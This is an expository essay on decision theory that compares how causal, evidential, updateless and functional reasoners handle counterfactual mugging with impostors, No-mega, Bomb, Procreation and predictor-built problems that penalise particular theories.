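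After tails, the agent has only the mugger's word that she tossed a coin, that she can predict people, and that heads would have brought $10,000. An impostor with no coin, no ability to predict people and no $10,000 could tell the same story and take the $100, and nothing that happened afterwards would show the agent which of the two it had met. Causal and evidential reasoners would not pay him, because they refuse to pay even a mugger they know to be honest.

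### How likely must the request be to be genuine?

Let g be the prior probability that the agent meets a genuine mugger, and i the prior probability that it meets an impostor, who always claims that the coin landed tails. The genuine mugger is worth $4,950 ex ante to an agent that pays, and the impostor costs it $100. So

V(pay) = 4,950g − 100i

and V(refuse) = 0. Paying is the better policy as long as impostors are less than 49.5 times as likely as genuine muggers.

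A genuine mugger asks for money only half the time, because half her coins land heads. The probability that a given request is genuine is therefore (g/2) / (g/2 + i), which is 1% when i = 49.5g. So the agent should pay only if the request is genuine with a probability above 1%. The same threshold follows from considering a single request. If it is genuine with probability q, there was an equal chance of a visit after heads that would have brought a payer $10,000. Judged from the prior, granting the request is therefore worth q × $10,000 − $100, which is positive only if q is above 1%.

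With this threshold, an updateless agent can be 98% sure that the person in front of it is a fraud and still pay. It would refuse most strangers who told a story like this one, because the probability that they are telling the truth is below the threshold.

The best evidence of honesty would be a record of people who received $10,000 after heads. A genuine mugger should have given prizes on about half her visits to payers. If a mugger has visited 20 payers and asked all of them for money, the chance of that happening with a fair coin is about one in a million. An impostor can build a convincing record only by giving out prizes, or by getting his friends to say that he did.

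Nesov's readers raised the question of trust when discussing a version in which the predictor asks the agent to murder 15 people. One objected that the agent is more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer. Someone replied that the same could be said of meeting Omega at all. Another suggested imagining a world where Omega is familiar and has long kept promises of this kind. The agent could then estimate q from what had happened to its neighbours, so the objection would be much weaker.

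### Larger prizes and Pascal's mugging

If the mugger demands D dollars and promises a prize of R dollars, paying is worthwhile only if the probability that the request is genuine exceeds D/R. If the mugger asks for $100 and says that heads would have brought $1 million, the threshold is 0.01%. If the claimed prize is $1 billion, the threshold falls to one in ten million. An impostor can name any prize because he will never have to pay it.

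This makes the case resemble Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward for his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but he maximises expected utility and his utility has no upper limit, so the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh his doubts. Pascal's mugger promises something in the actual future, however, so causal and evidential reasoners can also be persuaded to hand over their wallets. They will notice if the reward never arrives, whereas the victim of a fake counterfactual mugger never sees a promise broken.

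The usual remedies for Pascal's mugging also apply here. An agent with bounded utility eventually stops caring about larger prizes. Alternatively, an agent can trust the mugger less as the promised prize grows. If it thinks an offer of $R is genuine with probability 50/R, granting the request has an expected value of $50 − $100 = −$50 for any R, so it always refuses. It is reasonable for trust to shrink roughly this way because a genuine mugger needs the money to pay the prize, and far fewer people have $1 billion than could falsely promise it.

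### Impostors who go where the payers are

So far i has been a fixed number, but impostors appear because payers exist. An updateless agent should therefore evaluate the policy of paying with the number of impostors it would attract:

V(pay) = 4,950g − 100 × i(pay)

Suppose that each year one agent in a hundred meets a genuine mugger and one in ten meets an impostor. Paying is then worth $49.50 − $10 = $39.50 a year, and about 4.8% of requests are genuine. These figures assume that hardly anyone pays and only a few impostors try to collect. If a visit costs an impostor $20 in time and travel, he makes $80 from each visit to a known payer. Once impostors learn who pays, every payer can expect a visit from one each year. Paying is then worth $49.50 − $100 = −$50.50 a year, and only about 0.5% of requests are genuine.

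An updateless agent that foresees this refuses from the start. If it doesn't foresee this and keeps paying, it loses money because it is wrong about impostors, not because it chooses its policy from the prior. Impostors can also profit from an agent whose estimates are accurate. In the first year of the example, payers lose an average of $10 each to impostors and accept this as the cost of being eligible for genuine prizes. Paying remains the better policy as long as impostors take less than $49.50 per payer.

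An agent can limit these losses by paying only some of the time. If it pays with probability 0.19, an impostor collects $19 on average from a visit that costs him $20, so no new impostors come. If the genuine mugger responds by awarding her prize with the same probability, the policy is worth 0.19 × $39.50, or about $7.50 a year, which is better than always paying or never paying. This works only if impostors know how often the agent pays.

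Asking for proof would usually be better. Suppose every genuine mugger can show an audited record of past prizes, and only one impostor in twenty can forge one. An agent that pays only when shown such a record gains $49.50 − 0.05 × $100 = $44.50 a year, even if an impostor visits every year. An updateless agent can follow this rule because its policy can treat requests with a record differently from requests without one.

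### No-mega

No-mega, unlike an impostor, is honest. She gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay the mugger, so payers miss out on her prize. A forum user called Caspian introduced her in *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, along with a box that has a number p written on it. If the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability p and the mugger comes out otherwise. An agent that can bind itself before opening the box should commit to paying only if p is below about 0.33, where No-mega is less than about half as likely as the mugger.

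The right value of p for an agent to use is much less clear when there is no box. Yudkowsky answered that he had no reason to refuse the mugger unless he knew about No-mega. He would get nothing if No-mega asked what he would do without knowing about her, and $10,000 if she asked what he would do knowing about her. But this doesn't settle the matter for an updateless agent, because its prior may give No-mega enough weight that it refuses before anybody has mentioned her.

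Another commenter responded with "MetaOmega", who pays $10,000 to exactly those people No-mega would leave with nothing. In general, this cancellation argument pairs every such predictor with an equally likely one who treats payers as the first treats refusers, and vice versa.

One objection is that the mugger could also have a mirror image who cancels her out. The mirror image would tell the mugger's story and ask for the same $100 after tails, but after heads she would give the $10,000 to people who refuse. If the agent thinks that the two are equally likely, each with probability g, paying is worth 4,900g and refusing 5,000g. A defender can answer that the mirror image would have to lie, so an agent that knows the person asking is honest can rule her out. This is a good answer to Nesov's original problem, but it means that the cancellation argument also relies on his stipulation of honesty.

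One can also argue that No-mega is less likely than the mugger because her rule refers to the mugger's game and so takes longer to describe. Some formal priors halve the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit (binary digit) in its shortest description. If No-mega needs two more bits than the mugger, such a prior makes her a quarter as likely, which is already too unlikely to make refusing the better policy. But the same prior also makes impostors more likely than genuine muggers, because impostors need neither a fair coin nor an ability to predict people. If the genuine mugger needs six more bits than the impostor, impostors are 64 times as likely. This is above the limit of 49.5, so the agent refuses.

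### Does meeting the mugger count as evidence?

An updateless agent isn't supposed to update, so it seemingly can't conclude that No-mega hardly matters just because the mugger has turned up. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a forum discussion about No-mega, presents this as a dilemma. If the agent may use the fact that it has met the mugger, it needs a reason not to use the fact that the coin landed tails. If it may use neither, its choice depends on how likely muggers and No-megas were before it had learned anything about the world.

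One participant accepts the second option and says that a real agent would pay because muggers are more likely than anti-muggers under any sensible broad prior. Another replies that the honesty stipulation is meant to keep other predictors out of the problem, so anyone who finds that they still affect the answer should change the thought experiment. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a theory recommends in a given case, but it doesn't help an agent that has to decide whom to pay.

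An updateless agent can respond to what it sees without changing its prior. Suppose it will face a red button and a green button, with a sign showing which one pays $5. Its prior makes the sign three times as likely to name red as green. It then sees that the sign names green. What it does when the sign names green makes no difference in the worlds where the sign names red, so it presses green, even though those worlds still have three times the weight in its prior.

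When somebody asks for $100 after tails, the agent can likewise ignore every possibility in which its response to this request makes no difference.

| Possibility | What a policy of paying on request changes there |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever asks or predicts | Nothing |
| An impostor asks | Costs $100 |
| A genuine mugger, after tails | Costs $100 |
| A genuine mugger, after heads | Brings $10,000 |
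| No-mega | Loses a prize of $10,000 |

Only the first row drops out. This resolves the dilemma, because the agent isn't using one observation and ignoring another. The "heads" row and the No-mega row both stay because in each, somebody acts on a forecast of what the agent would do when asked. If the mugger shows an audited record, most of the impostors drop out as well, because the agent's response to a record doesn't affect an impostor who can't produce one.

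No-mega can reward refusers even in a world where the mugger never existed, so an updateless agent has to consider how likely No-mega is to exist in any world. This answers a commenter on *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, who argued that the mugger should still dominate the decision because meeting her is much more likely than meeting her while No-mega is also watching. Meeting the mugger can therefore help the agent recognise impostors, but the agent has to rely on its prior to dismiss No-mega.

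### Lizard World

Demski's *in defense of open minded udt* (2024) describes a more elaborate No-mega. An agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it will end up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards generously reward agents that update. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth refuses every counterfactual mugger for the sake of the reward in Lizard World, even though it can see that it isn't there.

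One reader objected that ordinary agents have the same problem, since they might start out confident that God will reward them after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed but thinks that updateless agents are worse off, because they also face the lizard problem. An agent that updates can stop worrying about Lizard World once it learns that it is on Earth. When another reader suggested that anti-lizards would cancel out the lizards, Demski admitted that he had overstated the danger but doubted that everything would cancel. He expects that an updateless agent with a broad prior will often care more about imaginary alternatives than about what it knows of its actual situation, unless someone designs the prior to prevent this.

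He also imagines a mugger who returns every week, asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and says that if the coin had landed heads she would have brought $10,000 every week. The payments total $260,000 over 50 years. The hundredth payment is as good as the first by the updateless calculation. One commenter was willing to keep paying but saw reason to doubt the honesty of someone who hadn't warned him about the later payments. An impostor would find this version attractive because one lie could bring in weekly payments for life.

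Demski considers requiring an agent to eventually choose as if it had updated on each thing it has learned. An agent that met this requirement would pay for a while, then treat the coin toss as settled and stop paying. This would limit what an impostor could collect by returning. But Demski doesn't insist on the requirement, and an agent that met it would lose some of the gains that updatelessness was supposed to secure.

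### Does the predictor have to deceive anyone?

In the version with a distant digit of pi, a genuine mugger also seems to need some deception. Suppose the digit is even, so she owes a prize to anyone who would have paid if it were odd. To find out whether an agent would have paid, she has to work out what it would do in a mathematically impossible situation. A capable agent in that situation could calculate the digit and find that it was even, so she would have to "spoof" the calculation by imagining the agent getting a false result.

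A critic of updatelessness argued in 2018 that the predictor can't cleanly forecast what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different. There are countless ways to calculate the digit, some of them heavily disguised, and to keep a false digit consistent across all of them she would have to change all of mathematics. If she falsifies only the obvious calculations, her forecast depends on how the agent calculates the digit. An agent that uses a disguised method still gets the true answer, realises that she is only imagining it, and pays, since this costs it no real money. It then collects the prize. An agent that uses an ordinary method believes the false result and may refuse to pay, in which case it gets nothing. The critic concluded that the problem is unfair because it rewards how the agent thinks rather than what it does.

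One reply was that the critic had missed the point of the example, which is to use a digit so distant that the agent can't calculate it in advance. Another commenter gave a fuller answer by constructing a case that needs no spoofing:

1. At first, everyone can carry out only 10^5 steps of computation. This is too few to learn anything about whether the 10^10th digit of pi is odd or even.
2. During this time, the predictor estimates the probability p that the agent will pay her $1 later if the digit turns out to be odd.
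3. Later, everyone can carry out 10^100 steps, which is enough to calculate the digit.
4. If the digit is even, the predictor pays the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent may pay her $1 or refuse.

The predictor knows no more about the digit than anyone else when she makes her forecast, so she never has to imagine anyone getting a false result. She could be a causal reasoner with an incentive to forecast accurately. If odd and even are initially equally likely and she forecasts the agent correctly, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50, and refusing is worth nothing.

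This example answers the objection that the predictor must falsify mathematics, but it gives no protection against impostors. An agent that first hears about the game after calculating an odd digit still has only the predictor's word that she made a forecast and would have acted on it. The delay gives an honest predictor a chance to prove herself by publishing p and depositing the $10 with a third party before anybody knows the digit. But an agent that saw her do this could also have signed a contract to pay, so the case would lose some of its original difficulty.

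### The blackmailer's reputation

The evidential reasoner in XOR blackmail relies just as heavily on someone else's honesty. A homeowner who pays can take the letter as good news only if the predictor really investigated his house and predicted his response. An impostor could send the same letter to every house on the street without checking any of them for termites.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%, as before, and the honest predictor is infallible. If the impostor is k times as likely as she is, the chance of termites given the letter is 0.01k / (0.99 + k) for a payer and (0.01 + 0.01k) / (0.01 + k) for a refuser. Since termites would cost him $1,000,000, the evidential reasoner pays $1,000 if the refuser's chance exceeds the payer's by more than 0.001. This holds when k is below about 19, so he too will pay someone who is very probably a fraud.

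An impostor is more likely to be exposed here than in counterfactual mugging, because one payer in a hundred will later find termites and know that the letter was false. But exposing him would solve only part of the evidential reasoner's problem, since a homeowner who pays loses $990 on average even when the blackmailer's letter is true. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, an updateless agent would welcome proof that its mugger is genuine, because a policy of paying genuine muggers makes money on average.

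## Do functional reasoners accept losses they can see coming?

An updateless agent that pays the mugger after tails knows that it will get nothing for its $100. FDT sometimes recommends a much larger loss of this kind, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with a blackmail case. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, the agent can stop it only by paying $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that an agent that would refuse will pay.

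A policy of paying costs $1,000, because the blackmailer always runs the program on agents that pay. A policy of refusing costs $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000). The functional reasoner therefore refuses, even when it has the blackmailer's letter and knows that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. It would pay if the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1%, the demand divided by the damage.

In Schwarz's version, the blackmailer asks for only $1. One reader objected that FDT recommends paying when the demand is this small and the blackmailer is fallible. Schwarz replied that the blackmailer could be more reliable. If the threatened damage is $1,000,000, a functional reasoner refuses to pay the $1 as long as the blackmailer errs less than once in a million cases.

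### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case with even higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left because the simulation took Right. If the simulation had taken Left, she would have left that box empty. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note explaining what she predicted and where she put the bomb. The agent has a happy life and will never face another predictor.

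Causal and evidential reasoners pay the $100. A functional reasoner concludes that if its procedure returned "Left" on seeing the bomb, the simulation would have returned "Left" too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and it would save $100. It therefore takes Left and burns to death.

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing $10 million. The two policies then compare as follows.

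| | Take Left even if it holds a bomb | Take Right if Left holds a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a bomb in Left | 1 in 10^24 | Almost 1 |
| Expected loss before looking | Far less than a cent | Almost exactly $100 |
| Loss once the bomb is in view | $10 million | $100 |

With these values, FDT recommends Left even if the predictor is far less reliable, as long as she errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions.

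MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state the world is in and what each act would yield, it should choose the act that yields the most. FDT violates this principle. MacAskill argues that a similar principle would cover near-certainty, in reply to the possible objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact.

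Whether FDT recommends Left depends on what the simulation saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. The table assumes it saw a bomb. One of his readers pointed out that if it saw an empty left-hand box instead, it would have taken that box to avoid paying $100, and the predictor would have forecast Left. An agent that finds a bomb can then conclude that the predictor made a mistake. Its response to the bomb has no bearing on the forecast, so a functional reasoner takes Right like everyone else. The objection therefore works only if the predictor tests how the agent responds to a bomb.

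### Is taking Left like losing a good bet?

Commenting on MacAskill's essay, Demski compares the objection to a gambler wrongly calling a bet at excellent odds irrational because he lost it. Demski also thinks a decision problem should include a reliable way of putting agents into it. The process MacAskill describes almost never puts an agent that takes Left in front of a bomb, so Demski would judge the agent by how it does in the whole process.

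The comparison breaks down because the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't withdraw his stake once the dice have landed. Accepting a tiny risk of death to save $100 is sensible, and people take greater risks for less whenever they drive to the shops. But those drivers don't know that they will crash, while the agent knows that taking Left will be fatal.

Another reader suspected that Bomb relies on people's poor intuitions about tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes Left less horrifying, but the agent still knowingly loses $1,000 to avoid paying $100.

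Other readers replied that Guaranteed Payoffs must be false, because it tells Parfit's traveller not to pay the driver once he is safe in the city. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the traveller should pay. But unlike the traveller, the agent facing the bomb has gained nothing from its disposition to take Left, and it would have lost only $100 if disposed to take Right.

MacAskill can also accept the figures in the table, because he proposes to evaluate dispositions and acts separately, each by its expected effects. On this view, it can be right to become the sort of agent that takes Left but wrong to take Left when there is a bomb in it.

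### Making the bad outcome inconsistent

Soares gives another defence in *Decisions Are for Making Bad Outcomes Inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent on the website of MIRI, the research institute behind FDT. His examples include XOR blackmail and the transparent boxes, but the argument also applies to Bomb. Suppose the predictor never errs. Before deciding whether to put a bomb in Left, she works out what the agent would do if it saw one there. If it would still take Left, she predicts Left and leaves the box empty. Such an agent can't find a bomb in Left, because that would mean the predictor had erred.

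Soares thinks all decisions work this way. A deterministic agent considers several acts, though only one is consistent with how it is built, and a good decision procedure makes the bad outcomes inconsistent. He sums up the view as "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". The agent's readiness to take Left prevents the bomb from being there, so it never escapes a bomb by taking Left.

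This is a good answer if the predictor is infallible, because FDT then never leads anyone to burn. But MacAskill's predictor occasionally errs, so an agent can see the bomb, take Left and die without contradicting anything in the scenario. A defender can then say only that this hardly ever happens.

This doesn't help an agent already facing the bomb. It had one chance in a trillion trillion of ending up there, but Left is now certain to kill it. Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." As in his reply to the argument from riches, he considers only how well an agent chooses once it faces a problem. He thinks CDT generally does better than FDT by this test.

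Soares's correspondent raises a similar objection, and Soares answers that he can simply act as he would have committed to act. That answer gives an uncommitted agent no reason to take Left once it sees the bomb.

Some defenders reply that the agent can't be sure it is real. One reader told Schwarz that a person who refuses to pay a reliable blackmailer is probably only a hypothetical version of himself in the blackmailer's imagination. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The doubt is more reasonable in Bomb, where the predictor ran a simulation of the agent that may have been conscious.

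If the agent might be the simulation, its choice depends on whom it cares about. Taking Left in the simulation would save the real agent $100. But an agent that cares only about itself should take Right, because if it is the simulation, it will end whatever it chooses, and if it is real, taking Left will burn it. One of MacAskill's readers, who is sympathetic to UDT, concedes that UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". He thinks this is a problem for a theory about how humans should choose.

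### Procreation

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that having them would make his life miserable, though he would much rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Schwarz gives no figures, so suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to the man, a miserable life is worth 60 and never existing is worth 0. The man thinks there is a 50% chance that his father faced the same choice. If FDT recommends having children, the man exists and is miserable, which is worth 60. If it recommends not having them, there is a 50% chance that his father had none and the man never existed, so the expected value is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. A functional reasoner therefore has children.

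In the Procreation problem, a man who follows FDT chooses to have children even though he knows it will make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT, so he reasons that he might not exist if FDT recommended against having children. Causal and evidential reasoners in his position don't have children, because they already know that they exist. If their fathers also followed FDT, they exist for the same reason that he does, but their lives are worth 100 and his is worth 60. The father made no prediction about his son, so FDT recommends having children only because the son treats his father's choice as an output of his own decision procedure.

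Defenders object that this comparison unfairly favors the causal reasoner, because the functional reasoner's father shared his son's theory and the causal reasoner's father did not. If each father had followed his son's theory, causal reasoners who faced the choice would have had no sons. This is true, but it describes a different case from Schwarz's, in which the sons have the same kind of father and the same options and differ only in how they choose. Schwarz's comparison therefore meets Wells's condition of equal opportunity.

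Some of Schwarz's readers argued that the case is impossible. They reasoned that the father would have had children only if his own existence had depended on the same choice, which requires a grandfather who faced it too, and so on back through the generations. The first ancestor to face the choice would have had no such reason to have children, so he would have remained childless. Schwarz answered that the man only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

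This answer works, because the first ancestor could have had the same evidence and been mistaken. Suppose a man faces the choice, then his son does too, if he has one, and neither can tell which of the two he is. Each then thinks there is a 50% chance that his father faced it. If FDT recommends having children, both men have lives worth 60. If it doesn't, the first man has a life worth 100 and the second never exists. The policy of having children has the higher average value only if someone who never exists counts as a life worth 0. Among people who live, those who refuse always do better. This makes Procreation a harder case for FDT than Bomb, where the agents who take Left are better off in all but one case in a trillion trillion.

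A reader of Schwarz's post suggested a case in which a functional reasoner hands over money. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she worked out on Monday what FDT would recommend he do on Friday. It recommended returning the $9, which amused her, so she gave him $20 instead of $10. If FDT recommends returning the money, Fred ends up with $11, and otherwise with $10. So he returns the $9, though he has the $20 in his wallet and Alice can't take it from him.

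### When do two agents run the same procedure?

These verdicts depend on whether the simulation, the father or Alice's calculation is connected in the right way to the agent's own decision procedure. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that Newcomblike problems assume this connection and that critics overlook it. One can stipulate the connection in a thought experiment, but an agent also needs a way to recognise it.

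MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their decision procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking two boxes. Some readers accept that recommendation, because a Scot who takes two boxes doesn't change what the predictor believes about Scots. MacAskill replies that the original appeal of one-boxing didn't depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

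He also imagines a series of predictors that runs gradually from a simple physical process to something like a mind. At some point, a tiny change would make FDT switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Readers answered that every theory's advice can change suddenly, as when a small increase in price makes a traveller choose another hotel. But the traveller is almost indifferent between the hotels when he switches. If a predictor either runs the same procedure as the agent or doesn't, and it is 99% accurate, one-boxing goes from being $1,000 worse to being $979,000 better. FDT can avoid this jump only if the connection comes in degrees, and nobody has said how to measure those degrees.

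MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which procedure a physical system runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever the first doesn't, and omits it whenever the first shows one. The two calculators run different procedures if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same procedure in different notation if it means "positive".

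This problem is less serious in Bomb than it sounds. Whatever symbols the simulation prints, the predictor leaves the box empty in response to one of its outputs, which settles that this output means "Left". It is harder to rule out unrelated physical processes that also count as running the reasoner's procedure, because on most accounts of computation a physical process runs many procedures at once. MacAskill suggests that part of the American economy might happen to match FDT's procedure, in which case a functional reasoner would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice. Demski agrees that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account, but thinks that theories of consciousness also need to say which computations are taking place.

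Functional reasoners would avoid the loss in Procreation if two decisions counted as the same only when their inputs were identical. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent imagines a different output for one particular input, which includes its whole model of the world and its observations. The father had different memories and lived in a different time, so his choice was the output for a different input, and the son could treat it as fixed and remain childless. But the same definition would stop functional reasoners from cooperating with a twin who had grown up in another town.

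A looser definition would preserve this cooperation, but it would need a rule for how far an imagined change in one output should spread to others. Schwarz warns that without such a rule, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Soares's correspondent suggests modelling similar agents as drawing their acts from related probability distributions, with allowance for what each has learned since they diverged, and Soares thinks this is general enough. But a man deciding whether to have children would still have to estimate how closely his reasoning resembles his father's, and if the estimate is high enough, FDT recommends having them even though doing so will make his life miserable.

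## Can a predictor penalise any decision procedure?

For every decision procedure, there is a problem in which some other procedure earns more. Critics devised XOR blackmail for evidential reasoners and Bomb for functional ones, and the seller with her two boxes takes money from causal reasoners. In this sense, a predictor can make any theory look bad if she knows which one to target. But it doesn't follow that she can make every procedure lose money.

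### Paying by the name of the theory

The crudest way to penalise a decision procedure is to check which theory the agent follows. An example is Discrimination, a problem from forum user drnickbone's post *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), which concerns TDT, the forerunner of FDT. Box A always contains $1,000. Box B is empty if the predictor detects that the agent runs TDT, and otherwise contains $1 million. The agent's choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, so everyone should take both. The TDT agent gets $1,000 and everyone else gets $1,001,000.

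Anyone can write such a problem for any theory by changing the theory it names, as with the predictor who rewards people for choosing in alphabetical order. The TDT agent makes no mistake when the problem penalises TDT, because nothing it could have done would have earned it more. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem someone also gave every causal reasoner $1 billion just for turning up. One-boxers would leave much poorer than two-boxers, but they would still be right to prefer $1 million to $1,000.

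drnickbone dismisses Discrimination as clearly unfair and looks for problems in which an agent's reward depends only on which boxes it takes.

### Simulating a fixed theory

His first attempt is a variant of Newcomb's problem:

1. Before the agent arrives, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem.
2. She puts $1,000 in box A. She puts $1 million in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and nothing if it took both boxes.
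3. She tells the real agent all this, except what the simulated agent did. The real agent then takes box B or both boxes.

The predictor simulates a TDT agent, regardless of who is about to choose. A real TDT agent takes only box B, because it reasons that the simulated agent will make the same choice, so it would get $1,000 by taking both boxes and $1 million by taking only box B. A causal or evidential reasoner can use the same argument to conclude that the simulated agent took one box and that box B is therefore full. Its own choice is not connected to the simulation, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

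The shortfall can be much larger than $1,000. If box A contains $999,000, the TDT agent still does better by taking only box B, while the others get $1,999,000.

Unlike in Discrimination, the predictor never examines the agent's theory. She fills the boxes the same way for everyone, and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. The TDT agent therefore can't use the two-boxers' excuse that they had worse opportunities, because it has two full boxes in front of it and takes only one.

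A TDT agent can't avoid the penalty by changing theories either. If TDT required an agent to rewrite itself as a causal reasoner on hearing the rules, the simulated agent would do so too and take both boxes. Box B would then be empty, and the real agent would get $1,000.

This recipe doesn't work against every theory. If the predictor simulates a causal reasoner instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty and nobody can get the million. The causal reasoner gets $1,000, which is the most available to anyone.

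One of drnickbone's readers suggested a version that treats causal reasoners and TDT agents alike. The predictor tosses a fair coin, simulates a causal reasoner after heads or a TDT agent after tails, and fills box B if the simulated agent took only that box. The real causal reasoner takes both boxes and gets $1,000 after heads or $1,001,000 after tails, an average of $501,000. The real TDT agent takes only box B and averages $500,000.

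The causal reasoner is $1,000 ahead, but it would be odd to credit his theory. If CDT recommended taking only box B, both simulated agents would do so and he would get $1 million every time, so CDT's advice costs him $499,000. If TDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would always be empty and a TDT agent would get $1,000. TDT's advice therefore earns its followers $499,000. They finish behind only because each theory's advice affects the payoffs of both groups.

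### Putting the prize where the agent won't look

The predictor can also simulate an agent that is about to choose between two boxes, and put $100 in the box that the simulated agent didn't take. An agent that always takes the same box in the same situation gets nothing, whatever its decision theory.

An agent can do better by choosing at random, provided the simulation doesn't reproduce its random numbers. If it takes the left box with probability p, it finds the money with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½, where the agent wins $50 on average. People face this sort of problem when they choose a safe's combination or an escape route, since a predictable choice helps an adversary.

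Death in Damascus has the same structure. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the traveller a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, and has Death choose a city with the same probabilities as the traveller. Going to either city for certain earns 0, and choosing evenly between them earns 5 on average, which is the maximum.

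These problems penalise any agent for being predictable. An agent that can't randomise does worse than one that can, but two agents that choose with the same probabilities earn the same on average, whatever their theories. If the predictor can also foresee the random numbers, no agent ever wins, so none does worse than another. To make one theory do worse than the others, the predictor has to simulate that theory no matter who is choosing, as in the variant of Newcomb's problem.

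### Ten boxes

drnickbone's second problem does this. There are ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take only one. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing the problem and worked out how likely it is to take each box. She has put $1 million in the box it is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, she has used the one with the lowest number.

The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 1/10. A real TDT agent chooses with the same probabilities as the simulated one, so its chance of taking the box with the money is at most 10%. It does best by taking each box with probability 1/10. All ten then tie for the lowest probability, the money goes in box 1, and the agent wins $100,000 on average.

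An agent with another theory can work this out and take box 1, which gives it $1 million for certain. The TDT agent can work it out too but can't use the result, because if TDT agents chose box 1, the simulated agent would do the same and the money would be in box 2. With a thousand boxes instead of ten, a TDT agent's chance of winning would be at most 0.1%, while agents with other theories could still win every time.

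The table compares the four problems.

| | What the predictor examines | What a TDT agent gets | The best another agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The agent's theory | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's problem with a simulated TDT agent | What the simulated agent takes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes, $100 in the one not taken | What a simulation of the real agent takes | $50 on average | $50 on average |
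| Ten boxes | How likely a simulated TDT agent is to take each box | $100,000 on average | $1,000,000 |

The ten-box problem depends heavily on how the predictor breaks ties. If she chose at random among tied boxes, every box would be equally likely to contain the money, and nobody could have more than a 10% chance of finding it.

Much the same happens if she can only estimate the probabilities by counting choices in many simulations. When the simulated agent chooses each box with equal probability, chance determines which box has the lowest count. Box 1 is then hardly more likely than the others to contain the money, and the other agents lose nearly all their advantage.

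The predictor could instead treat the boxes as tied unless the counts differ significantly. After a billion simulations, she would miss only a tiny bias. A TDT agent could favour box 1 by that tiny amount and win very slightly more than 10% of the time, while everyone else would still win almost every time. The predictor could also read the simulated agent's program and prove that the probabilities are equal, though this may be hard if the program keeps drawing more random numbers depending on earlier ones.

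### A problem for every theory

The ten-box problem can be adapted to any theory X, not just TDT, as long as the predictor can calculate X's choice probabilities. She simulates X instead of TDT, and a follower of X will win at most 10% of the time.

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, reaches a similar conclusion without simulations or random choices. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if theory X permits taking it, and contains $2,000 if X doesn't. The agent knows this and may take one box. There are three possibilities:

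- If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If X permits either box, the opaque box is empty. An agent that always takes the transparent box gets at least as much as any follower of X, and more than those who sometimes take the opaque one.

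The result is weaker in the last case, because a follower of X who always takes the transparent box also gets $1,000. But following X doesn't guarantee this.

Adding an exception to the theory helps only temporarily. Suppose X permits only the transparent box, and a new theory, X+, agrees with X except that it recommends the opaque box in this problem. Followers of X+ get $2,000. But the predictor can build the same problem around X+, and its followers will then do worse than someone else. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior, the predictor can fill the boxes according to what the theory permits for an agent with that prior.

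To set this up, she only has to work out what X permits, which must be possible if people can follow X. She doesn't need to predict anyone's choices, so someone who doubts that reliable predictors of human choices could exist can still accept the argument.

The conclusion needs careful wording. Let V(X, P) be the average amount that followers of X earn in problem P. The claim is:

For every X, there are a P and a Y such that V(Y, P) > V(X, P).

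P and Y both depend on X. In the ten-box problem built around TDT, causal reasoners always win the million, which is the best possible result. To penalise causal reasoners, the predictor has to build a different problem, in which TDT agents may do well. The argument also doesn't produce a single Y that beats every X. Skalse's Y may just be X with its advice reversed in P.

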